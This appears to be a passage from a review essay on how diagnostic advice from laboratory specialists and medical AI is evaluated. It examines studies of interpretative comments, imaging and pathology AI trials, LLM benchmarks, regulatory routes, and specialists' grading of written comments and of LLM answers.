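Most of the other evidence on comments concerns patients who take thyroxine for an underactive thyroid. Doctors adjust the dose by measuring thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH), which rises when the dose is too low and falls when it is too high. In a typical comment, the laboratory points out that the dose is too low or too high, suggests a change and asks for another test in six weeks.

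In 2004 Kilpatrick, who later wrote the draft guideline, published a study from Hull that compared patients' results before and after the laboratory began adding such comments. The findings were mixed, but he thought fewer patients were taking too little thyroxine afterwards. In the guideline he calls this an "apparent change in clinician behaviour". Comparing two periods cannot separate the effect of the comments from that of anything else that changed in the meantime, such as new guidance for GPs.

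*Adding interpretative comments to results of thyroid function tests* (Mallorie, James and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, compared results from two neighbouring English hospital groups (NHS trusts) over the same period of nearly eight years. Both used the same type of analyser. In Buckinghamshire, a consultant reviewed every abnormal thyroid result and added comments, while software marked normal results "Euthyroid or adequate replacement". In Oxford, the laboratory added no comments, although staff could phone a GP about a very abnormal or unexpected result.

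The researchers took the median TSH of each patient who seemed to be on thyroxine. This median was within the normal range for 83.4% of 18,242 patients in Buckinghamshire and 83.9% of 31,655 in Oxford. They report that the difference is statistically significant (p < 0.0001). But a difference of half a percentage point between groups of this size should give a p-value of about 0.15, so chance could easily explain it. The reported value may come from a test that also separated high results from low ones.

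Fewer patients had a high median TSH in Buckinghamshire than in Oxford (7.3% against 9.7%), but this may not support Kilpatrick's finding, because Buckinghamshire used a higher cutoff. It counted a result as high above 4.94 mU/L, while Oxford used 4.20, so a patient with a median between the two would have counted as undertreated in Oxford and normal in Buckinghamshire. Oxford still had a slightly higher proportion of normal results, and Mallorie and colleagues note that a common range might have widened that difference.

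The median also hides delays. Suppose two patients each have six TSH tests. The first has one result of 8 and then five of 2, because the doctor corrects the dose at once. The second has two results of 8 and then four of 2, because the doctor waits for another test before correcting it. Both have a median of 2, so this measure could have missed the benefit even if comments had saved many patients months on the wrong dose.

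Among patients whose TSH was stable, 64.3% in Buckinghamshire and 46.4% in Oxford had their next test on time. Among those whose TSH was not yet stable, 3.3% did in Buckinghamshire, where laboratory comments recommended a new test after six weeks, compared with 44.5% in Oxford. That 41-point gap is hard to dismiss, though Mallorie and colleagues doubt that the differences matter clinically. The figures may be unreliable, however. The paper gives the median interval for stable Buckinghamshire patients as 243 days, or about eight months, which is impossible if 64.3% of them waited at least ten months. It seems to have swapped the labels for stable and unstable patients.

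This study was an observational comparison, although Kilpatrick's guideline calls it "placebo-controlled". Nobody assigned patients or practices to receive comments, and Oxford's GPs received no dummy comments. Buckinghamshire's patients were also older, with a median age of 61 compared with about 55. The study is good evidence that two areas with different policies had similar TSH results, but weaker evidence that comments have no effect.

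### Standard messages about diabetes

In a randomised trial from December 2005, researchers in Newcastle upon Tyne added standard messages, usually under 30 words, to laboratory reports for patients with type 2 diabetes. Some practices received advice on controlling blood sugar or cholesterol. Later, some received advice on blood pressure or a reminder to inspect patients' feet, which diabetes can damage. The researchers had usable data from 32 practices.

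Practices that received the reminder recorded 26% more foot inspections. The other messages had little effect. Blood sugar, cholesterol and systolic blood pressure did not improve, and diastolic blood pressure fell by only 0.5 mmHg. Blood pressure control became slightly worse among patients with early signs of kidney damage, but this analysis had data from only 21 practices and the researchers suspected a statistical artefact. Diabetes care in Newcastle was already among the best in England, which left little room for improvement.

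### Advice on which tests to order

Advice can also reach doctors before they order a test. *Clinical decision support improves the appropriateness of laboratory test ordering* (Delvaux, Piessens and colleagues, 2020) studied 280 GPs in 72 Belgian practices. All the GPs ordered tests electronically and entered the reason, such as fatigue, thyroid disease or a check-up. In practices chosen at random, the software then suggested a set of tests based on guidelines written by Flemish family doctors. The GPs could add or remove tests before sending the order.

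The researchers divided the number of appropriate tests by the total number of tests ordered and necessary tests left out. This proportion was 21 percentage points higher with the software's suggestions, and GPs ordered about 24 tests at a time instead of 31. But the researchers defined "appropriate" by the same guidelines they used to build the software. A GP who accepted every suggestion without thinking would have received a perfect score, so the 21 points mainly measure how often GPs followed the advice.

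The number of missed or delayed diagnoses is a more independent check. Clinicians who did not know which GPs had received suggestions found a possible diagnostic error in 2.4% of patients whose GPs had received them and 3.0% of patients whose GPs had not. This difference could be due to chance. Delvaux and colleagues could therefore conclude that ordering fewer tests had not noticeably increased errors, but not that the advice had reduced them. They also counted omitted tests for only four conditions, so the trial provides little evidence on how often GPs failed to order a needed test.

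Human reviewers have changed orders too. *Bringing the clinical laboratory into the strategy to advance diagnostic excellence* (Lubin, Astles and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which genetic counsellors at a US reference laboratory checked requests for complex genetic tests and contacted the doctors who had ordered them. Their reviews changed 26% of the requests and reduced bills by an average of $48,000 a month. The researchers did not measure whether diagnoses improved.

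### Specialist teams for complex tests

Some hospitals have diagnostic management teams, groups of specialists who help doctors choose tests and interpret complex results for individual patients. The teams cover tests that many doctors rarely see, where advice should be most valuable. Lubin and colleagues write that the teams' usefulness "appears self-evident", but they found no studies showing that the teams consistently improve diagnosis.

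A later study, *Impact of diagnostic management team on patient time to diagnosis* (2024), compared cases at one hospital before and after a team began interpreting clotting tests. Cases that the team reviewed were twice as likely to reach a conclusion that confirmed or ruled out a clotting disorder. But the team's job is to write such conclusions, so their number was almost guaranteed to rise. It matters more whether the conclusions were correct and whether doctors treated patients differently because of them.

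A team at Vanderbilt University wrote rules for choosing genetic tests on bone marrow. Adam Seegmiller, who led the work, told the journal American Health & Drug Benefits that following the rules in every case would save insurers and other payers $1.25 million a year. This is an estimate of cost savings, and running fewer tests benefits patients only if the remaining tests are the right ones.

Other programmes try to make sure somebody acts on a result. Kaiser Permanente in Southern California searches its records for patients with a poor kidney result and no repeat test within 90 days. In a study of 12,396 patients that Lubin and colleagues describe, 6,981 had another test after staff contacted them, and doctors diagnosed chronic kidney disease in 1,550 of those. Some of these patients would no doubt have been diagnosed eventually, but the programme addresses the step between plan and action,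 where the Dutch GPs lost ten points with or without advice.

### Why the results differ

The Dutch trial and the English comparison disagree most sharply, and they differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| | Oosterhuis and colleagues, trial | Mallorie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcomes without the advice | 47% | 84% |
| Patients counted | Those in whom extra tests had confirmed a suspicion | All who seemed to be taking thyroxine |
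| What the doctor received | New test results and a comment | A comment on results already ordered |
| Outcome | A panel's judgement of the GP's actions | The patient's median TSH |
| Comparison | Random assignment | Two areas with different policies |

The first row suggests that the Dutch GPs had more to gain. Mallorie and colleagues estimate that an average British GP looks after about 80 patients with an underactive thyroid, and GPs who used the Oxford laboratory told the researchers they were confident about reading the results. Kilpatrick likewise expects a doctor in training to benefit more from a comment than a hospital specialist would, and considers interpretation necessary for tests that most doctors cannot read, such as complex amino acid profiles. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because none of these researchers gave the same comments to novices and experts and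 compared the effect.

The Dutch GPs also learned something they could not have worked out for themselves. An experienced GP learns nothing new from a comment that a TSH of 8 suggests too low a dose, but an unrequested ferritin result may reveal the cause of a patient's anaemia. Specialists can add less in this way when the laboratory's automatic rules already catch more cases. In a British survey that Murphy discusses, some laboratories automatically measured magnesium when calcium fell below 2.20 mmol/L, while others did so only below 1.50, which leaves many more cases for a specialist to find.

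These studies don't settle whether individual advice works better than routine comments. In Buckinghamshire a consultant reviewed every abnormal thyroid result, but the wording of the comments was often standard. Mallorie and colleagues suspect that GPs may ignore comments when they see so many of them. The reminder in Newcastle was the same for every patient, but it still led to more recorded foot inspections. AHRQ also reports that changes to the standard wording of infection results, such as explaining that yeast in the urine can be normal in a patient without symptoms, have led doctors to stop unnecessary treatment. Routine text may be enough when it concerns one simple action.

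The Dutch and Buckinghamshire results differ in size partly because of which patients were counted. Only about 12% of the Buckinghamshire samples carried a comment that the dose seemed too high or too low. If those comments had helped as much as the Dutch advice, by 23 points, the effect across all patients would have been less than 3 points. An effect that size should still have been visible among nearly 50,000 patients, but Buckinghamshire had no lead. So either the comments helped much less than the Dutch advice, or the median TSH and the differences between the two areas hid their effect.

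Study design alone doesn't explain why the results differ. The Dutch and Newcastle trials were both randomised, but one found a large improvement and the other found mostly small effects or none. Among the non-randomised studies, the one on the clotting team had favourable results and the one on thyroxine did not.

The choice of outcome probably matters more. Effects were largest when researchers asked doctors for their opinion and smallest when they measured something in the patient's body. The Newcastle trial had the same pattern within it, as doctors recorded more foot inspections but patients' blood sugar stayed the same. A doctor can inspect a foot in a few minutes, but lowering blood sugar takes longer and also depends on the drugs and the patient's habits.

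Advice can also do harm. Kilpatrick gives the example of a patient at high risk of thyroid cancer returning, whose doctors may deliberately prescribe enough thyroxine to keep TSH low. A laboratory that doesn't know about the cancer may advise a lower dose, and a GP who follows that advice will make a good decision worse. The Dutch trial cannot show how often this happens, because each patient was in only one group. Its gain of 23 points could mean that advice improved 23 decisions in every 100 and made none worse, or that it improved 30 and made 7 worse.

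## What do standard evaluations of diagnostic AI measure?

Researchers usually test diagnostic AI by giving it finished cases and comparing its answers with the correct ones. This measures accuracy, and often speed, but no doctor has to decide anything about a patient. When researchers tested laboratory comments, by contrast, they looked at what doctors did after reading them. Some studies of diagnostic AI do go beyond accuracy and speed. Radiology has a scale for how far a study goes, and it predates most of today's AI products.

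### Six levels of evidence

In *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging*, Fryback and Thornbury (1991) sorted studies of medical imaging into six levels. The table applies these levels to an AI system that looks for cancer in biopsies.

| Level | Question | What researchers might measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical quality | Does the system work reliably? | Whether it gives the same answer twice for one slide |
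| 2. Diagnostic accuracy | Is its answer correct? | Sensitivity and specificity |
| 3. Diagnostic thinking | Does it change what the doctor believes? | Diagnoses with and without it |
| 4. Treatment decisions | Does it change the plan for the patient? | Treatments offered |
| 5. Patient outcome | Does the patient do better? | Survival, quality of life |
| 6. Benefit to society | Is it worth the cost? | Cost per year of healthy life gained |

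Success at a lower level is necessary for success at a higher one but doesn't guarantee it. An AI system may find every cancer without changing any diagnoses, because the pathologists had already found them all. It may also correct a diagnosis without changing the treatment, or change the treatment without helping the patient.

Consultative value belongs mainly at level 4, where the Dutch trial of reflective testing measured it. For a change in plan to count, the new plan also has to be better than the old one.

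The meaning of level 3 has changed since 1991. For Fryback and Thornbury, it concerned the referring physician, the doctor who asked for the scan. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) uses a version for AI in which a typical level 3 measure is how well radiologists read scans with and without the software, so a product can now reach level 3 without any treating doctor having seen its output.

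### Accuracy on stored cases

Most accuracy tests use the records of past patients and provide level 2 evidence. Researchers establish who had the disease, for example from biopsies or later follow-up, and choose the score above which the AI's output counts as positive.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services. The system's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each mammogram. Specificity was 94.3% for the AI and 95.2% for the radiologist.

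Both sensitivities look poor partly because the researchers followed the women for 39 months. A cancer that appeared three years after the mammogram may not have been visible on it, but it still counted as missed. With a shorter follow-up, the same readings would probably have shown higher sensitivity, so sensitivities from two studies are comparable only if their reference standards match.

The researchers then ran the system on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care. The new data differed enough from the stored data that they had to reset the threshold. An accuracy figure therefore depends on the cases tested as well as on the AI.

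### Readers with and without AI

In a reader study, several doctors read the same cases with and without AI, often weeks apart so that they forget the first reading. Comparing each doctor's results with and without AI lets researchers detect small effects with few readers. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a study in which AI raised radiologists' sensitivity from 83% to 86% and their specificity from 77% to 79%. The radiologists averaged 146 seconds per case without AI and 149 seconds with it.

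Doctors in such a study know that no patient's treatment depends on their answers. They also tend to answer a narrower question than they would at work, where a diagnosis may combine many slides with other information and influence the choice of treatment.

Timing studies measure either reading time, the minutes a doctor spends on a case, or turnaround time, which also includes waiting. A system can halve reading time while barely changing turnaround time. Time has no level of its own in the hierarchy. A faster answer counts at level 5 if it benefits the patient and at level 6 if it saves money, but researchers have to demonstrate either benefit separately from the time saved.

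### Exam questions and written cases

Researchers often test LLMs with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that let them compare many models. Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to score because each has one correct option. In a vignette benchmark, the model reads a written case and answers in its own words, and researchers compare its answer with one prepared by experts.

*CardioBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026) has 2,263 questions based on the records of heart patients at a Shanghai hospital. Sixteen cardiology physicians prepared the reference answers and divided most of them into key points, such as a diagnosis, a drug to avoid or a reason to call for urgent help. A model's score depended mostly on how many of these points it mentioned, and partly on a rating of the whole answer. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced, scored highest of the seven models tested, at about 63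 out of 100.

CardioBench covers much more of a specialist's work than a test of sensitivity. The models had to propose treatment, recognise patients who were getting worse and explain conditions to patients. But Li and colleagues left out cases with missing necessary information, poor images, or contradictions in the record that prevented them from settling on an answer. Those are some of the cases in which a doctor most needs a specialist. They might also have left out the record of the 60-year-old woman with the false potassium result if nobody had discovered the contamination.

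The benchmark also has 215 multiple-choice questions on ethics, each with five options. The seven models averaged 17.3%, below the 20% expected from random guessing. Perhaps the wrong options were unusually tempting, the answer key was debatable, or the models did not answer in the required form. The score alone is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, examined the questions in six public health benchmarks. They used an LLM to classify 20,034 questions and removed those that seemed to come from health professionals, which left 18,707. Laboratory results appeared in 5.2% of these and imaging reports in 3.8%. Raw clinical documents, such as pathology reports or discharge summaries copied from a patient's record, appeared in 110 (0.6%).

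The classification seems reliable enough to support such large differences. A second LLM agreed with about 90% of the labels on one benchmark, and two physicians who checked 80 questions found 97% of the labels reasonable. Some health data appeared in 42.3% of questions, but much of it was step counts and sleep records from wearable devices. Nearly 92% of the questions were single messages, which don't test whether a model would ask for a missing fact, as a specialist might ask how the nurse took the blood.

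Rajkomar and colleagues left out professionals' questions, so their percentages apply only to tests of AI for the public. CardioBench, for instance, contains many laboratory results. Rajkomar and colleagues did not test whether models do worse on laboratory reports, but they argue that a high average score on these six benchmarks provides very little evidence either way.

### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

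The Swedish MASAI trial measured more than detection. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of mammography screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI helped decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them find suspicious areas.

Among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it. The difference was just short of statistical significance (*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning). In a later analysis, the rates were 6.4 and 5.0, and radiologists using AI had 44% less reading to do (*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*).

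Finding more cancers isn't always good, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms, and treating those only does harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which are missed by screening and found before the next screening or within two years of the last one. If the additional cancers found with AI would soon have caused symptoms, fewer interval cancers should follow.

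Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 women against 93. The trial's main purpose was to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse than the standard method, which the researchers had defined in advance as at most 20% more interval cancers. The results were compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. AI-supported screening was therefore within that limit, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers.

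Sensitivity was clearly higher with AI, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus the interval cancers, so it rises whenever radiologists find more cancers, even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. If the AI group had found the same 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women but had the control group's rate of 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000, its sensitivity would have been 78.4%. About two thirds of the improvement would therefore have appeared even if AI had prevented no interval cancers.

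The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel notes that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which it takes as a sign of real benefit. This evidence is reassuring but indirect. Interval cancers are closer to level 5 than detection is, but they are still a proxy for the outcomes that matter most to patients, such as whether fewer women die.

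### Prostate biopsies in three English hospitals

Paige Prostate, a commercial AI system, marks suspicious areas in prostate biopsies and suggests a Grade Group for the cancer, from 1 (least aggressive) to 5 (most aggressive). In the Articulate Pro study, Browning, Colling and colleagues introduced it into routine work at three English hospital trusts (*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, 2026).

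The study first recorded how pathologists worked without AI. Then, at two of the three sites, pathologists completed and locked their own reports on 386 cases before opening the AI's output. If a pathologist's report and the AI's output differed in certain ways, the pathologist had to order another stain or ask a colleague. In the last phase, pathologists at all three sites could consult the AI whenever they liked.

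In the phase with locked reports, the final report differed from the pathologist's own in 21 cases (5.4%). Boards of specialists at the two hospitals judged that five of these changes (1.3% of all cases) could have affected how doctors managed the patient. For example, one man could now choose monitoring instead of immediate treatment, although he chose treatment.

It is hard to tell how many of the 21 changes were due to the AI. Pathologists often disagree about grades, so asking a colleague would have changed some reports anyway. Nineteen of the changes were to the Grade Group, and in 10 of those the final grade differed from the AI's suggestion. In two cases the AI suggested a higher grade than the pathologist's, and the final grade was lower. In another the AI's grade matched the pathologist's, and the grade still changed. The AI may have contributed by prompting a second look, but the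 researchers did not send similar cases for a second opinion without it.

Pathologists also behaved differently because they knew the AI's output was coming. One noticed a tiny suspicious area and would have ordered a special stain if working without the AI, but instead locked the report as benign because they expected the AI to flag the area. It did, and the final diagnosis was a low-grade cancer. The researchers counted this as a change after AI assistance, although the pathologist might have found the cancer without it.

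To measure time and the use of special stains, they compared the last phase with the first.

| | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean turnaround time without AI | 163 hours | 134 hours | 303 hours |
| Mean turnaround time with AI | 131 hours | 140 hours | 274 hours |
| Cases with special stains, without AI | 39% | 26% | 40% |
| Cases with special stains, with AI | 24% | 14% | 21% |

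Only site A's change in turnaround time was statistically significant. At site B, a second pathologist reviews every case before a meeting about the patient's treatment. The meeting largely determines when the report is ready, so faster reading could hardly shorten the turnaround. Browning and colleagues nevertheless assume that with AI every biopsy result would arrive a day earlier, and estimate on that basis that it could save British patients 100,000 days of waiting a year.

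The fall in special stains was significant at all three sites. But this is a before-and-after comparison, like the Hull study of thyroid comments, and the group of pathologists at site C had partly changed. Using fewer stains is an improvement only if the omitted ones were unnecessary. The mix of diagnoses and grades stayed much the same, which is reassuring, but nobody checked the diagnoses against an independent standard.

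The researchers measured the AI's own accuracy against the final report, which the pathologist had written with the AI's help. If the AI had led a pathologist to make a mistake, its answer would have been counted as correct. Browning and colleagues say their study covers levels 1 to 4. It does go further than most, but its evidence for level 4 is specialists' opinions on what might have happened to five patients.

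### How many products have evidence beyond accuracy?

The broadest recent survey covers 173 radiology AI products on sale in Europe and papers published up to March 2023. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues found no peer-reviewed evidence for 34% of the products and evidence of only technical quality or accuracy for another 35%. The other 31% had evidence that went beyond accuracy (level 3 or above), compared with 18% of the 100 products in a similar 2020 survey.

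*Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* (Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2026), a newer and narrower survey, found 16 products that analyse lung nodules. Six had no published evidence, and two had evidence only of accuracy. The other eight had evidence beyond accuracy, but only one reached level 4. The other seven stopped at level 3, which may mean only that radiologists read scans better with the software. None of the 60 studies in the survey measured patient outcomes.

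In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 AI devices on the US market to registered clinical trials. Three of those trials had a main outcome that directly mattered to patients, such as death or serious illness. The researchers acknowledge that the true numbers are probably higher. They found trials mainly through registration numbers in the regulator's device summaries, so they could easily have missed a trial that a university ran later.

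Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They found clinical performance studies for 505 of 903 American devices. The two counts are compatible because a performance study can be a test on stored cases. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a critique of how people talk about medical AI, reports that only 8% of the studies of these devices were prospective and only 2% were randomised trials.

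### Reporting guidelines and regulators

Three guidelines list what researchers should report when they publish. STARD-AI, for studies of diagnostic accuracy, covers where the data came from, how the researchers prepared them, what the reference standard was, and which version of the AI they tested. TRIPOD-LLM, for studies of language models, covers details such as the exact model, the prompts, and who judged the answers and how. DECIDE-AI, for the first small studies in real care, covers how people used the system, how often they followed its advice, and what errors and harms occurred.

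DECIDE-AI comes closest to consultative value, because it covers the person receiving the advice. But these guidelines only improve how a study is reported, and better reporting does not make an accuracy study measure consultative value. Such standards are also voluntary. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI for heart scans, reports average compliance of 63% with an older checklist for imaging AI.

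Regulators can demand evidence before a product goes on sale. Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale but doesn't require a new prospective trial. A manufacturer with a novel device can use the De Novo route, which requires independent proof of safety and effectiveness. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must supply clinical evidence.

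The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires clinical evidence for each product and monitoring after sale, but the public cannot see the data. Pathology software has come under separate rules for laboratory tests. *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology* (Matthews, McGenity and colleagues, 2024) found that 24 of 26 products had reached the European and British markets by self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that its product meets the rules. Software that writes advice also needs approval. In 2025, an LLM was certified as a medical device in Europe for the first time. It searches guidelines and published research to help doctors make decisions.

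These routes generally don't require a manufacturer to show that doctors make better decisions with the product. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI for cancer pathology, says that a product's value at a particular hospital also depends on how staff prepare samples, which patients they see and what doctors do with the results.

Devices with weaker evidence may also be less safe. In Ren and colleagues' data, manufacturers recalled 2.6% of the devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8% of those without one. But they recalled only 43 devices in all, and the link between recalls and missing evidence was weak and uncertain after adjustment for other differences between devices.

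### The case for accuracy and speed

Once researchers have the cases and the correct answers, they can easily repeat an accuracy test on every new version of a system. A trial can take years. The Swedish trial enrolled its first woman in April 2021, and its interval cancer results came out in January 2026. Developers may replace software several times in such a period, so a trial's results can apply to a version that nobody uses any more.

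The results are also easy to compare and check. Li and colleagues gave seven models the same questions, which would be far harder to do with seven hospitals and their patients. If somebody disputes a sensitivity of 80%, an auditor can go through the cases one by one. It is harder to check a claim that advice improved a doctor's decision, because there is no record of what the doctor would have decided without it.

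Accuracy is necessary, as Fryback and Thornbury argued. An accuracy test can also be enough to expose a bad product without a randomised trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a test of a widely used program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program missed 67% of patients with sepsis while setting off alerts for 18% of all patients in hospital.

Accuracy may even be sufficient for some products. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (2021), their report of the 2020 survey, Van Leeuwen and colleagues argue that software that only takes a measurement a radiologist would otherwise take may need no evidence above level 2, and that larger studies would mainly make it more expensive. This is convincing when doctors already know what to do with the measurement, but much less so when the software tells them what to do.

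Speed also has value of its own. A patient waiting to hear about a possible cancer benefits from an earlier answer even if the treatment stays the same, and a pathologist who spends less time on easy cases has more time for difficult ones.

The designs differ most in which of a specialist's five tasks they can test. The table shows what each design usually measures, though researchers could extend most of them, for instance by including spoiled samples.

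| Design | Choosing the test | Trusting the sample | Interpreting the result in context | Proposing the next step | Being understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on stored cases | No | No | Partly: agreement with a reference standard | No | No |
| Reader study | No | No | Yes, by the specialist reading the case | Sometimes, such as recalling a patient | No |
| Timing study | No | No | No | No | No |
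| Multiple-choice questions | If asked | If asked | Yes, on paper | Yes, on paper | No |
| Vignette benchmark | If asked | Rarely, because unclear cases are often removed | Yes, on paper | Yes, on paper | Partly: graders judge the explanation, but no recipient acts on it |
| Routine use, as in Articulate Pro | Partly: counts extra stains but not whether they were needed | No | Yes, by comparing reports before and after AI | Partly: specialists judge the likely effect | No |
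| Randomised screening trial, as in Sweden | No | No | Yes, through cancers found and missed | Partly: decisions to recall women | No |

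## How is written diagnostic advice graded, and how does AI score?

Most of the designs in that table compare an answer with the correct one. Written advice is harder to grade, because a specialist can prevent a serious mistake by asking for a new sample without naming a diagnosis. Laboratory specialists have graded one another's written comments since at least the early 2000s, and researchers now grade AI in similar ways.

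### How specialists mark one another's comments

Schemes for external quality assessment of comments on laboratory results run in Britain, Italy, Australasia and the Asia-Pacific region. In 2016 an international group of laboratory specialists proposed a common design for them. The organisers anonymise a real case and post it online as a laboratory report, with the patient's age and sex, the doctor's brief notes and the results. Each participant writes a comment as if the doctor had asked for an opinion. The group suggested a limit of about 250 characters, or some forty words, and 10 to 24 cases a year.

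A panel of four to seven assessors marks the comments without knowing who wrote them. Participants then receive their marks, the panel's model comment and a short discussion of the case. Most external quality assessment tests a laboratory, but this kind tests the individual who writes the advice.

Each comment gets a single mark from 1 to 5 covering accuracy, thoroughness, clinical merit and clarity. The table applies the proposed scale to comments on the case of the 60-year-old woman whose contaminated sample gave a potassium of 6.3 mmol/L and a calcium of 1.4. The comments and their marks are made up for illustration.

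| Mark | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5, optimal | Same interpretation as the panel's, leading to the best diagnosis or follow-up | "Potassium 6.3 with calcium 1.4 suggests EDTA contamination, so please do not treat yet. Creatinine is normal. Repeat today with a closed system." |
| 4, good | Similar interpretation, leading to an acceptable diagnosis or follow-up | "Unexpected potassium and calcium with normal creatinine. Please repeat today before acting." |
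| 3, neutral | Contributes nothing but does no harm | "Hyperkalaemia and hypocalcaemia." |
| 2, unsatisfactory | Leads to an inadequate diagnosis or follow-up | "Potassium raised. Suggest repeat at next routine visit." |
| 1, poor | Leads to a major diagnostic error or inappropriate follow-up | "Hyperkalaemia due to the new drug. Stop it and start treatment to lower potassium." |

The first comment is short and specific to this patient, answers the doctor's question as far as the sample allows, and includes what to do next. The last comment is just as short and specific and answers the question more directly, but it is dangerous, and an assessor can tell only by connecting the potassium with the calcium.

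An empty comment repeats in words what the doctor can already see in the figures. The Association for Clinical Biochemistry and Laboratory Medicine's *Best Practice when providing interpretative comments on laboratory medicine reports*, which Kilpatrick wrote for British laboratories in 2014, gives the example of a comment that consists only of "hyponatraemia", the medical word for low sodium. Laboratories should comment only where this adds clinical value.

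If the doctor has provided too little information, the guidance recommends that the laboratory ask for more. If that isn't feasible, the laboratory should write that it cannot advise further, because a guess may do more harm.

Assessors have to predict what a doctor would do after reading a comment, and they may disagree. One may consider the comment "hyperkalaemia and hypocalcaemia" harmless, while another expects it to prompt treatment and gives it a 1. The scale is meant to measure consultative value, but it records what specialists expect doctors to do, which may differ from what doctors actually do.

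Wording causes disagreement too. In the 2016 proposal, "possible" means a likelihood above 50% and "consistent" means one above 99%. Doctors often write "consistent with" when the findings merely fit a diagnosis, so a reader who doesn't know the convention could mistake the proposal's strongest term for a weak one.

An average mark can also hide a dangerous comment. Nine marks of 5 and one of 1 average 4.6, which looks excellent. Someone who wrote only empty comments would average 3, higher than someone who wrote equal numbers of good and poor ones.

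Assessors in these schemes have judged some comments unacceptable, and advice from people without enough expertise can be dangerous. But the schemes cannot show how common such comments are in daily work, because participants know a panel will mark their comments and may take more care than usual. The 2016 group also called for evidence that taking part improves participants' comments.

### Specialists' marks for AI

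In 2023 a working group of the European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine gave ChatGPT ten invented laboratory reports, as a patient might after a check-up. In *Potentials and pitfalls of ChatGPT and natural-language artificial intelligence models*, Cadamuro, Cabitza and colleagues report that seven laboratory specialists scored each answer from 1 to 6. The median scores were 6 for relevance, 5 for correctness, 4 for helpfulness and 6 for safety.

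ChatGPT scored low on helpfulness for much the same reason that an empty comment gets a low mark. One report showed the pattern of thalassaemia trait, which is usually harmless, in a 26-year-old woman. ChatGPT correctly wrote that her red cells were small and pale but suggested no specific cause. It also missed the urgency of two critical values, a dangerously low glucose in a man on too much insulin and a very low haemoglobin in another woman, who needed immediate attention. It advised this second woman to see a doctor in much the same way as it advised people with mild anaemia. The median safety score was still 6, because most of the other reports contained nothing urgent.

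That version of ChatGPT is long out of date. In September 2026, Ulutaş and Pekmezci, in *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support*, published a test of three much newer models on all 100 cases in a textbook for medical students and junior doctors. The models answered the book's open questions, about three per case. Two consultants gave each answer four scores from 1 to 6, without knowing which model had written it.

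| Measure | What it covers | ChatGPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Whether the diagnosis was correct | 5.7 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Interpretation | Whether the answer explained the findings correctly | 5.6 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| Management | Whether further tests, treatment and follow-up were appropriate | 5.4 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Safety | Whether the advice avoided harm | 5.6 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
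| Total | Sum of the four scores, at most 24 | 22.5 | 21.1 | 20.6 |
| Fully correct diagnosis | Share of cases | 88% | 84% | 82% |
| Clearly unsafe advice | Share of cases | 2% | 4% | 5% |

All three models scored lowest on management, the part that tells a doctor what to do next. The differences in unsafe advice are too small to rank the models. ChatGPT gave two unsafe answers in 100, so its true rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%.

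The totals call for some caution. DeepSeek's four average scores add up to 20.1, but its reported total is 20.6, and rounding can explain only about half of that gap. Adding the scores also lets high ones offset a dangerously low one. An answer with perfect scores for diagnosis, interpretation and management plan but the lowest safety score would still get 19 out of 24. It helps that the consultants recorded clearly unsafe advice separately, but this count covers only obvious cases. An answer not counted as unsafe might still recommend too many tests or delay an urgent referral.

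The consultants agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 for the diagnosis and 0.78 for unsafe advice. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The consultants had a reference answer for every case, which may have made agreement easier.

### Textbook cases and real patients

Textbook cases make a model look better than it would on real patient records. An author chooses the details that lead to the diagnosis and arranges them in a coherent story, whereas real records have gaps, contradictions, several diseases at once and results from bad samples. The book was already in print, so its cases or similar ones may have been in the models' training data. The book also covers tissue and blood films, but the models received only text, so someone had already looked through the microscope and described the findings.

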